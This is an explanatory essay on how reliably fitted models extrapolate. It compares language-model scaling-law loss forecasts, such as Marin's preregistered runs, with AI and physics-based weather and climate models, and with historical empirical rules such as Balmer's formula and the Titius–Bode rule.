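In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss by fitting a power law plus an irreducible loss term to far smaller training runs. It published the forecast and the outcome together, so outsiders could not check that the forecast had come first.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested a similar method in the open. They wanted to predict models that developers over-train, which means training a small model on far more text than the compute-optimal amount because a small model is cheaper to use afterwards. Their formula is

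L = E + (a · M^η + b · M^(−η)) · C^(−η)

where M is the number of training tokens per parameter. It follows from the Chinchilla formula if the exponents for parameters and data are equal. For any fixed M, the reducible loss is a power law in compute, and over-training changes only the coefficient.

Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula's four unknowns to only five small runs, four with 20 tokens per parameter and one with 320. They then used the fitted law to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or about 640 per parameter. Training that model took 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined. They report that the prediction was accurate, as was their prediction for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens.

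This shows that a fit using very little compute can work, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance, because the researchers trained the target models themselves in the same study. They also removed a group of small models that had done better than the trend, and attributed those models' better results to more training steps.

Preregistration removes some of this doubt, because the forecaster publishes the prediction before the outcome is known and can't revise it afterwards. The Marin project, which began at Stanford University in 2024 and now belongs to the non-profit Open Athena, preregisters predictions for its large training runs.

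Marin's *About Delphi* describes a suite of language models built to one recipe, which sets the model size and training settings for any compute budget. The budgets range from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Marin fitted a scaling law to the small models and kept the runs at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations out of the fit. Its preregistered forecast for the largest run, a model with 25 billion parameters, was within 0.2 percent of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run.

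Marin then moved to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives a forecast loss of 2.252 for the first large one. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that the run's loss came within 1 percent of the forecast, and Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports the same for a second model, Snowball.

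| Run | Parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Error in final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 25 billion | all | 628 billion | within 0.2% |
| First mixture of experts | 129 billion | 16 billion | 1 trillion | within 1% |
| Snowball | 67 billion | 2 billion | 10 trillion | within 1% |

According to a summary published with Liang's post, the first mixture-of-experts run had a lower loss than forecast. Given the 1 percent margin, the final loss would be between about 2.23 and 2.25. A lower loss is good news for the developers, but it is as much a forecasting error as a loss that is too high by the same amount.

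In August 2026 Marin started training a much larger model, with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active per token. The forecast again came from runs 300 times smaller. About two weeks into the run, Hall wrote that it was "lining up with our predictions". The run finished on 5 November after 18 trillion tokens. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls the forecast a lower bound on performance, because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run. This makes the run a less strict test than Delphi, since a result better than forecast would not count against the forecast.

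### How large an error of 0.2 percent is

Most of a large language model's loss is irreducible, and a forecaster gets no credit for predicting the part that doesn't change. The refit of the Chinchilla formula by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a sense of the proportions, although Delphi trained on different text. For a model with Delphi's 25 billion parameters and 628 billion tokens, it gives

L = 1.817 + 0.117 + 0.101 = 2.035

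An error of 0.2 percent of the total loss is 0.004. The reducible loss is only 0.217, so the error is 1.9 percent of it, nearly ten times the reported figure. This share depends on the estimate of the irreducible loss. It would be 1.3 percent with the original Chinchilla coefficients, which include a lower estimate.

Comparing the error with the improvement that the forecaster had to predict avoids this problem. By the same formula, a model trained with 1/300 of the compute, at the same number of tokens per parameter, has a loss of 2.418. The larger model's loss is 0.383 lower, and an error of 0.004 is 1.1 percent of that improvement. In a real case, both losses can be measured, so the result does not depend on a fitted floor.

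Developers may care most about the equivalent in compute, since they pay for compute. The next table lists all these measures for the example.

| Measure | Error of 0.2% | Error of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Units of loss | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| Share of the reducible loss | 1.9% | 9.4% |
| Share of the predicted improvement | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Compute shortfall with the same effect | about 10% | about 40% |

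On these figures, a loss only 1 percent above the forecast matches the result the developer would have got with 40 percent less compute.

The share of the predicted improvement is also the measure closest to the climate scientists' skill score, which compares a projection with a forecast of no change. If "no change" means the large model does no better than the small one, an error of 0.2 percent gives a skill score of about 0.99, and an error of 1 percent gives about 0.95. The warming projections averaged 0.69.

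Much of that difference arises because the forecasting tasks differ. Developers choose the inputs to a training run, can repeat small experiments until the settings are right, and learn the outcome within months. Climate scientists had to assume what emissions would be for decades, and even now they know the actual forcing only roughly. Correcting for the forcing removes only part of this disadvantage, because natural variation and the uncertainty in the forcing remain.

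Loss is also only loosely related to what a model can do. Gadre and colleagues predicted models' average error over 17 benchmarks to within 1 percentage point, but the predictions in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) were off by an average of 6.9 points on the four tasks that were hardest to predict. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the losses OpenAI published for its own models differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that time to reasoning models and to training after the initial stage. A perfect forecast of the initial loss would have missed that progress. He also warns that losses from different companies are hard to compare, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way and tests on its own data.

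### When the recipe changes or breaks

Every forecast of loss assumes that the large run will work like the small ones, so a curve fitted to small, stable runs cannot predict an instability that appears only in a larger one. Marin encountered such an instability before Delphi, when it trained a 32-billion-parameter model. According to Marin's retrospective, the model was largely a scaled-up version of a recipe that had worked at 8 billion. Between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps, the loss became unstable. Hall recalls that the team had chosen the settings without much testing, and that rescuing the run took "much surgery". The most important change was to normalise some of the signals inside the network's attention layers.

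Dial's account of the preparations for the 535-billion-parameter model lists several faults of this kind. In about one run in ten, an error in a distributed calculation made the size of the network's last layer collapse on about one step in 10,000. In another case, the settings looked fine until the team raised one learning rate. A 1.2-fold increase raised the largest gradient spike from about 6 to about 60 times the median, and a 1.4-fold increase raised it to about 700 times. Removing a small penalty on the size of the output scores made the loss diverge in models trained on a lot of text. No scaling law would have revealed these faults, which the team found by running the hardware hard for a month and inspecting plots by eye.

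A forecast also becomes invalid when the training recipe improves. According to Hall, the first mixture-of-experts recipe gave a theoretical speedup of 6.7 times over Delphi's. In the Chinchilla example, 6.7 times the compute would lower the loss by about 3 percent. Applying the Delphi law to the new model would therefore have produced an error of roughly 3 percent, about 15 times Delphi's error. Marin avoided this by fitting a new law to new small runs. During the 535-billion-parameter run, however, the team twice changed the mix of training data and twice lengthened the passages that the model reads. If the final loss differs from the forecast, it will be hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the scaling law and how much from these changes.

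Forecasts can miss even when the training recipe stays the same. Bryant and Liu found a 2.3 percent error for the Chinchilla formula, more than ten times Delphi's. Forecasts also depend heavily on the largest of the small runs used to fit them. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an online tool for a later stage of training, lets users remove these runs from the fit. Its predictions for larger models get worse without the largest small run, and the fit collapses as more are removed. The usual error bars give little warning of this. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found in simulations that standard confidence intervals are too narrow beyond the fitted range of compute, because they assume that the formula is correct.

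### Forecasts that nobody publishes

Published results probably overstate how well scaling laws extrapolate, because companies have a reason to announce successful forecasts but can blame a failed one on the training run and not report it. One failure, Kaplan's advice on model size, did become public because other researchers could repeat the experiments.

Marin's work is less open to this objection than most. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* includes disappointing results, such as changes to the training data that brought no major improvement, and the project shows its large runs live. But its three completed forecasts come from one team using closely related methods, so they are not three independent tests.

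The climate projections are also not fully independent tests. Three of the 17 come from Hansen's 1988 model and two from an earlier paper of his, and all 17 were tested against overlapping stretches of the same temperature record. Selection bias is less of a problem, because Hausfather and colleagues searched the literature and included every projection they found that met their criteria, whether or not it proved accurate. No one has published a comparable survey of loss forecasts that includes the failed ones.

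## Physics-based and data-fitted models forecasting the same thing

Forecasts of warming and forecasts of training loss are hard to compare because the tasks are so different. Weather forecasting allows a fairer comparison, because physics-based models and neural networks fitted to past weather now forecast temperature and wind for the same days. The neural networks are usually more accurate on ordinary weather. On weather more extreme than their training data, early neural networks were clearly less accurate than the physics-based models, and newer ones have caught up on some kinds of event but not all.

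A conventional weather model solves much the same equations as a climate model, starting from the current state of the atmosphere. An AI weather model replaces the equations with a neural network, which takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state six or twelve hours later. Repeating this step gives a forecast for several days ahead. Most of these networks learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model, so even a purely data-fitted model trained on it learns partly from physics.

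### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on weather beyond the range of their training data. For each land grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, and counted any later value beyond these limits as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are far from independent, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

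The AI models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. The physics-based model was HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution forecast. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made). All three AI models forecast wind better than HRES.

The ranking reversed for record heat, cold and wind, where HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts only a few days ahead. The ranking on records was also reversed in 2018. Fewer than one in a thousand temperature values in the test were heat records, so the AI models' poor results on them hardly affected their overall scores.

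The AI forecasts were generally too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold, and they predicted too few records. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The physics-based model, HRES, underestimated record heat and wind only mildly, and its error for record cold stayed nearly constant as the margin grew. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because physical equations still apply at temperatures nobody has recorded, while the networks essentially interpolate between past weather patterns.

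### Newer models that forecast probabilities

The three AI models belong to an older generation, as the weather researcher Leonardo Olivetti points out in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026). Each gives a single forecast, and developers often train such models to minimise squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the comparison with HRES unfair.

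Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 40 °C and the record is 39 °C. A model that forecasts the average will predict 38 °C, which is below the record, even though the chance of a new record is 50%. HRES runs a single simulation that ends up near one of the two outcomes, so it sometimes predicts a record.

Averaging helps explain why the AI models forecast too few records, but it doesn't fully explain their larger errors. If the high turns out to be 40 °C, the average forecast is wrong by 2 degrees, while a forecast picked at random from the two outcomes is wrong by either 0 or 4 degrees and has a root-mean-square error of 2.8. Averaging should also matter least at short lead times, when the outcome is least uncertain, but HRES was furthest ahead at those lead times. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage on record days, perhaps its finer resolution.

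To avoid the problem, Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same day whose spread gives a probability for each outcome. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen (an operational version of the GenCast model) and WeatherNext 2 (also called FGN), against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also tested the physics-based ensemble after a simple statistical correction that uses past errors to adjust its average and spread in each grid cell. The first column of results shows how much each forecast improved on the raw physics ensemble's probabilities for heat records. The other columns cover lead times from 12 hours to five days.

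| Forecast | Improvement three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Typical error on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | – | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1 K |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 1.4–2.9 K |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9 K |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9 K |

Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic AI models to face similar difficulties because they learn from the same data. Those difficulties did not make them less accurate than the physics ensemble for record heat in 2022. A simple correction, with six fitted numbers per grid cell and lead time, removed much of the physics ensemble's error and brought its typical error on records level with that of the AI models.

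The result depends on which data the forecasts are scored against. The table uses the analyses from which the European Centre starts its own forecasts. These contain about 796,000 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains about 623,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. When Wessel's team scored the forecasts against ERA5, the physics ensemble gave better probabilities for records three days ahead. Against 5,778 weather stations, the AI models led again, by 7 and 10 percent. The stations are the better test because neither AI model trained on them directly, so the AI advantage on record heat is probably real but smaller than in the table.

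### Removing strong hurricanes from the training data

Weather that sets a record in one place may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data. The heat that broke London's record in July 2022 would have been unremarkable in Baghdad. To test a model on weather unlike any in its training data, researchers have to control what that data includes.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI weather model called FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than those in its training data. They removed every moment from the 1979 to 2015 training data when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so the removed quarter of the data included nearly all hurricanes and typhoons of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison,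 they trained other versions on the full data and on data missing a random quarter that contained no such storms. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The versions trained on strong storms forecast the new ones fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength, while the version trained without them failed. When that version's forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the predicted strengthening slowed sharply near that value, and the pressure barely fell below 980. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 kilometres per hour in a day, every forecast from this version stayed above 980 hPa for five days. Nearly all the forecasts from the other two versions fell below 970,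 the threshold for Category 5 in this experiment.

All three versions scored about the same on ordinary weather and weaker storms, so a forecaster could not have told from the usual scores which one to distrust.

Two other versions were trained without strong storms from just one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These did much better in the missing basin than the version trained with no strong storms, and for 3 of 13 western Pacific storms their forecasts were about as good as those from the version trained on the full data. Deep low-pressure storms outside the tropics remained in every training set but did not help the network forecast strong hurricanes. They draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, not from condensing water vapour as hurricanes do. Sun and colleagues conclude that the network can apply what it has learned in a new place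 if the storms there work in the same way. That may be why GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, a result Zhang and colleagues mention.

The lack of strong storms in its training data hurt FourCastNet's hurricane forecasts more than its violation of a physical constraint did. In a real hurricane, the wind nearly balances the difference in pressure between the centre and the edge. FourCastNet broke this balance near the storm's centre whether or not it had trained on strong storms, yet it forecast their strength fairly well when trained on the full data.

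Newer AI models forecast the paths of cyclones very well. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN predicted storm locations better than the European Centre's ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025. Both FGN and GenCast still underestimated peak winds. This may be due more to training on ERA5, which also underestimates cyclone winds, than to extrapolation. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* supports that explanation. It reports that a model with a dedicated cyclone database added to its training data forecast intensity better than specialised regional models.

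Data-fitted models are also weaker at forecasting storms that take unusual paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted storm tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

### A learned climate model and a sudden rise in CO2

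No one has observed weather at twice today's CO2, so a learned climate model has to train on a physics-based model's output. In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on simulations of three climates that had settled at one, two and four times a baseline CO2 level of 363 parts per million. They joined the network to a simple ocean model that exchanges heat with the air but does not compute currents.

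Researchers first tested the data-fitted model at three times the baseline CO2 level, which was not in the training data but fell within the range they covered. Its errors in average surface temperature were 74 percent smaller than those of a coarser version of the physics-based model, and it ran about 100 times faster than the full version. When CO2 rose by 2 percent a year, it also reproduced the surface warming well, but its simulated stratosphere cooled in jumps instead of steadily.

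After an abrupt quadrupling of CO2, the air in the physics-based model warmed over several years along with the ocean. In ACE2-SOM, the air jumped almost immediately towards its final temperature while the ocean was still warming. The air gained heat that came neither from space nor from the surface, which violates the conservation of energy. The ocean warmed at about the right rate, but only because errors in the heat flows largely cancelled.

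The network failed because the climate in every training example had already adjusted to its CO2 level, so high CO2 always occurred with warm air. It could do well in training by matching each CO2 level to its usual climate, without learning that CO2 warms the air gradually by reducing the heat that escapes.

Clark and colleagues checked this by changing the CO2 while holding the atmosphere fixed, much as physicists do when they calculate radiative forcing. The infrared leaving the surface depends on the surface temperature, so it should not have changed, but in ACE2-SOM it did. The heat escaping to space changed in the right direction but did not follow the logarithmic rule. Training on the simulation with gradually rising CO2 did not solve the problem.

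### Hybrids and tuned physics

Some researchers hope to combine the strengths of both approaches. NeuralGCM, a hybrid from Google, calculates the large-scale flow of air from the equations of motion and uses a neural network in place of the parametrisations. The equations should remain valid in new conditions, but the network might not, because it is fitted to past weather. Clark and colleagues cite NeuralGCM's developers among those who have reported limits outside the training range. Sun and colleagues note that NeuralGCM has no component designed for very rare events, and they think anyone who claims that a model can extrapolate to such events should have to demonstrate it.

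The physics-based models in these comparisons are also partly fitted to data, since modellers tune their parametrisations. To reduce the coarse physics model's errors, for instance, Clark's team weakened its formula for how mountains block the wind. The difference between the two models in the CO2 experiment is that the physics-based one approximately conserves energy at any CO2 level, while ACE2-SOM had to learn from examples how heat flows respond to CO2.

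### Extrapolating global temperature

An older comparison used much simpler fitted models. In *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change* (2011), the forecasting researchers Robert Fildes and Nikolaos Kourentzes compared a climate model from the UK's Hadley Centre with time series models, which extrapolate from patterns in past data. The time series models performed strongly, and the researchers found structural deficiencies in the climate model's forecasts. They were concerned with Lancaster University's "10 and 20 year ahead climate predictions", not with warming by the end of the century. For decade-ahead forecasts, they recommended combining statistical methods with the structure of a climate model.

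In *An evaluation of decadal probability forecasts from state-of-the-art climate models*, Suckling and Smith (2013) ran a similar comparison for forecasts up to ten years ahead. They used hindcasts, which are forecasts of past years made as if the outcome were unknown. Both the climate models and an empirical model called Dynamic Climatology did better than assuming an unchanging climate. Suckling and Smith expected physics-based models to eventually surpass empirical ones in a changing climate, but described this as a goal and said that progress towards it still had to be measured.

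The physics-based models therefore had no clear advantage at ten years. Most of the skill in ten-year forecasts comes from the steady warming that greenhouse gases cause, and a statistical model can extend that trend without representing its cause. Differences in emissions also take time to produce a clear difference in temperature. If one emissions path warms the world by 0.2 K per decade and another by 0.1 K, the resulting temperatures differ by only 0.1 K after ten years, which natural variation can hide, but by 0.5 K after fifty.

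The case for physics-based models is stronger for forecasts several decades ahead. In 1970, a trend fitted to the previous thirty years would have forecast little change or slight cooling, while most of the physics-based projections of that decade correctly predicted substantial warming. Suckling and Smith argued more generally that data-based models are unlikely to forecast realistically if the climate moves away from the conditions used to build them.

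### How far the results apply to scaling laws

The failures of AI weather models don't transfer directly to scaling laws. A weather network has millions of adjustable numbers and predicts many quantities at hundreds of thousands of places. It can fit its training data closely, but its predictions can still level off near the most extreme values in that data. The Chinchilla formula has five fitted numbers and one output. An exponent or the irreducible loss may be wrong, but the formula continues along a smooth curve past the edge of its data, so its predictions can't hit a cap there.

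Success on ordinary weather is no reason to trust scaling laws either. The networks' forecasts are largely interpolation, because most days resemble some day in the past four decades, whereas developers use scaling laws to extrapolate to training runs hundreds of times larger than those in the fit.

In both fields, a fitted model can fail because two inputs always changed together in its data. ACE2-SOM could not separate the effect of CO2 from that of warm air because the two always rose together in its training data. Similarly, a scaling law fitted only to runs with the same number of tokens per parameter cannot separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training data. In both cases the fit looks good, but the predictions fail when one input changes without the other.

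In the hurricane experiment, versions of FourCastNet with nearly equal average scores on ordinary weather differed greatly on the strongest storms. A language model's loss is also an average, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly on a rare kind of problem.

Statistical forecasts of global temperature are the closest match to a scaling law, because both use a simple model to predict a single, fairly smooth quantity. These forecasts were competitive with physics-based models for about a decade, while greenhouse gases rose steadily. The comparable condition for a scaling law is a stable training recipe. Developers can keep the recipe fixed, or fit a new law when they change it, but no one can do the same for the atmosphere.

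## Does a reliable forecast need a known mechanism?

Simple statistical models have forecast global temperature up to ten years ahead about as well as climate models, although they don't represent the cause of the warming. This is awkward for a common argument against AI forecasts, according to which no one should trust a scaling law without knowing why it works. Written out in full, the argument is:

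1. A forecast beyond the range of its data is reliable only if there is good reason to expect the underlying relation to persist there.
2. Only a known mechanism gives such a reason.
3. No one knows the mechanism behind scaling laws.
4. Therefore, forecasts that extend scaling laws beyond their data are unreliable.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who relies on such forecasts has to reject at least one of them.

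### Critics and defenders of scaling

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes close to this argument in *A new AI scaling law shell game* (2024). He calls scaling laws "empirical generalizations, not physical laws" and expects them all to stop holding eventually, as he thinks the first already has. In *An AI rumor you won’t want to miss*, he adds that they held while developers had enough fresh data and computing power. He also objects that no one ever gave a principled argument that scaling would eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that a language model presents as fact.

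Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a co-author of Kaplan's 2020 paper, concedes much of this. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the success of scaling was "almost entirely an empirical fact". In November 2024, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that there was "nothing but inductive inference" to show that the next two years would resemble the last ten (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). Simon Willison (2024) reproduces a Bloomberg report in which Amodei calls the term "scaling laws" a misnomer and says he would bet on the regularities continuing but is not certain.

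Both sides therefore accept premise 3 but disagree about premise 2. Amodei expects scaling to continue because of what he has seen so far. Critics predicted several times that language models would stall, for instance that they would never write a coherent paragraph, and each time a larger model or a new method overcame the obstacle. He and his colleagues also found similar curves for images, video and mathematics. He runs a company that sells AI models, so he benefits if people believe scaling will continue, but he doesn't benefit from admitting how little theory supports that belief.

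Some of the disagreement is about what the scaling laws are supposed to predict. The published laws predict loss, but Marcus thought the original law was failing because large unreleased models were reportedly less powerful than expected. Marin's later forecasts of loss were accurate to within 1 percent. Marcus's point about hallucinations is stronger, because a forecast of average loss doesn't determine how often a model will make things up.

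### Kepler's tables and two meanings of "reliable"

"Reliable" can mean that forecasts usually turn out right, or that people have good grounds to trust them beforehand. In the first sense, premise 1 is false. Johannes Kepler used his astronomical tables to predict that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun on 7 November 1631, and the French astronomer Pierre Gassendi saw it cross that day. The tables worked even though Kepler had the wrong mechanism in mind, a force from the rotating Sun that swept the planets around. Newton did not explain Kepler's laws until 1687.

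In the second sense, premise 1 is hard to deny, but the conclusion is weaker. It means only that no one has good grounds to trust the forecasts, which could still turn out to be accurate. A company deciding whether to pay for a large training run needs those grounds in advance, so the argument still matters. It succeeds only if nothing other than a mechanism can provide them.

### Balmer's formula and the Titius–Bode rule

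In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer studied the wavelengths of four lines in the light of glowing hydrogen. He found that a single formula gave all of them:

wavelength = 364.56 · n² / (n² − 4) nanometres

Setting n to 3, 4, 5 and 6 in Balmer's formula gives wavelengths of 656.2, 486.1, 434.0 and 410.1 nanometres. These match the measurements of the time to better than one part in 10,000, although Balmer had fitted only one number. For n = 7 the formula gives 397.0 nanometres. Balmer then learned that other scientists had already measured that line and several later ones in the series. Niels Bohr explained the formula in 1913 with his model of the atom, 28 years after Balmer published it.

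The German astronomers Johann Titius and Johann Bode had less luck with a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun, which they publicised in 1766 and 1772. In units of Earth's distance, the rule is

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 · 2ⁿ

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for Earth and so on outwards. Mercury fits only without the second term, and no known planet filled the place at n = 3.

| Body | Distance by the rule | Actual distance | Discovery |
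|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | before the rule |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | before the rule |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | before the rule |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | before the rule |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1801 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | before the rule |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 | before the rule |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | 1781 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | 1846 |

The Titius–Bode rule closely predicted the distances of Uranus and the dwarf planet Ceres before either was discovered, but it missed Neptune's distance by 29 percent. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier did far better with Newton's law of gravity. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the observed disturbances in Uranus's orbit, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. His calculation succeeded even though he had started from an inaccurate distance suggested by the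 Titius–Bode rule.

Both rules lacked a known mechanism, but the one that succeeded differed from the one that failed in ways anyone could check without one. Balmer's formula matched four of hydrogen's spectral lines almost exactly with one fitted number. The Titius-Bode rule needed three numbers, an exception for Mercury and an empty place between Mars and Jupiter, and still missed Mars and Saturn by about 5 percent. Only one solar system was known, so no one could test the rule on another.

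By these standards, scaling laws fall in between. The Chinchilla formula has five fitted numbers, and several rival formulas match the same few hundred training runs about equally well, so its fit is much less impressive than Balmer's. But researchers can train new sets of models whenever they like, and have done so many times with different text and types of network.

### Forecast errors for 53 technologies

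A long record of forecasts can also show how far to trust a method that uses no mechanism. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, acrylic fibre and Japanese beer. For each past year with enough earlier data, they took the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years and extended it up to 20 years ahead. They could then compare 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

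They derived a formula for how the errors should grow. If costs follow a steady trend with random shocks, the expected squared error is roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. Random shocks add up over time and produce the first term. The second comes from misjudging the trend, since even a small mistake in the yearly rate grows with every year of the forecast. With m = 5, going from one year ahead to 20 raises the sum from 1.2 to 100, so the typical error becomes about nine times as large.

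The real errors grew in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as high because a good year for a technology tends to follow another good year. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, they could give realistic odds for a new forecast. Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and they put the chance of a higher price in 2030 at about 5 percent. Their formula gives a central forecast of about $0.15 per watt for 2030, with a 95 percent range from roughly $0.02 to just over $1.

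Farmer and Lafond's method is a direct reply to premise 2. They judge how likely a trend is to continue from the error rate of thousands of similar forecasts. They concede that trends sometimes break, but the measured errors already include those breaks. Knowing more about causes would not necessarily have made the forecasts more accurate. They note, for example, that experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades.

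The test makes trend forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they would be in practice. The researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster partway through that record could not have known which ones to drop. Beyond about 11 years, the remaining technologies also tended to improve more slowly than forecast, although fewer of them had records that long.

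An error rate measured on past forecasts applies only to new forecasts of the same kind. Farmer and Lafond had data on dozens of technologies, but forecasts of training loss have a much shorter public record. Many of the best-documented ones come from a single project.

### Goodman's emeralds

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which observed patterns justify predictions about new cases. He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a chosen future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore support two forecasts for emeralds first examined after that date, that they will be green and that they will be blue.

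The same argument applies to scaling laws. One hypothesis is that loss follows the Chinchilla formula at every scale. Another is that loss follows the formula up to ten times the compute of the largest run so far, then stops falling. Both hypotheses fit every existing run equally well, so fitting curves to those runs can't decide between them.

Goodman argued that people should prefer entrenched terms, meaning those with a long history of successful use in prediction, such as "green", to terms with no such history, such as "grue". Power laws have a shorter history of successful use in deep learning, going back at least to experiments at Baidu in 2017, so on Goodman's view researchers can justifiably extrapolate them without knowing the mechanism. His argument is much less useful for choosing between two plausible power laws, such as one with a floor and one without.

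Goodman's puzzle also applies to mechanisms. The Stefan–Boltzmann law is a regularity, and someone could invent a rival that agrees with every measurement so far and departs from it next year. If only a mechanism can justify an extrapolation, physicists need a deeper mechanism to justify extending this law, and another to justify that one. At some point they have to trust a regularity because it has passed so many tests. Taken strictly, Premise 2 rules this out, so it would undermine climate projections as well as scaling laws.

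Much more evidence can support a forecast when its mechanism is known, though a forecast can be reliable without one. Physicists have tested the laws of radiation on furnaces, lamps and stars, and those tests all support applying the same laws to Earth. The evidence for an AI scaling law without a known mechanism comes only from training runs.

A record of reliable forecasts can also be evidence that a mechanism exists, even if no one has found it. Simon and colleagues argue that a model's loss is so predictable that there is probably a simple, undiscovered explanation. This gives some reason to expect the relation to persist, but it doesn't establish how far.

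### Relations that survive intervention

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that a relation is causal if it still holds when someone deliberately changes one of the quantities, at least over some range. This test does not require knowing the mechanism. A barometer's reading falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Hanging a heavier weight on a spring does stretch it further, and a person can rely on this without knowing anything about the atoms in the metal.

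Scaling laws for loss pass Woodward's test within the range of the experiments, because researchers choose the size of each model and the amount of text. They know that increasing either one lowers the loss and by how much, even though they can't explain why it falls by that amount. Premise 3 is therefore true of the mechanism that produces the power law, but researchers do know what causes the loss to fall.

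Curves that plot AI progress against the date are less reliable than formulas that relate loss to parameters and tokens. Researchers can't vary the date in an experiment, and it only stands in for spending, research and better hardware. If investment in chips or AI dried up, progress would fall behind the curve. A formula for loss could still hold even if no one could afford to train the next model.

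Forecasts based on interventions can also fail. A spring that stretches evenly under ten weights may bend out of shape under a hundred, with little sign of this in the first ten measurements. Forecasts can also go wrong when other causes aren't controlled. Kaplan and colleagues deliberately varied the size of their models, but their handling of learning-rate warmup and other settings still distorted their advice on the best size.

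A known mechanism matters more to a warming projection than to a forecast of training loss, because climate scientists can't run an experiment that doubles a planet's CO2 and measures the warming. They need physics to work out the kind of result that AI developers can often get by experiment.

### A limit that the curve does not show

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM calculated that halving a transistor's dimensions and voltage would make it switch twice as fast on a quarter of the power. Four of the new transistors would fit in the space of an old one, so the chip would get no hotter. Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors this way for about thirty years. Processor clock speeds rose from about 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Ten more years of the same growth would have taken them past 100 gigahertz, but desktop processors in 2014 ran at about 4 gigahertz.

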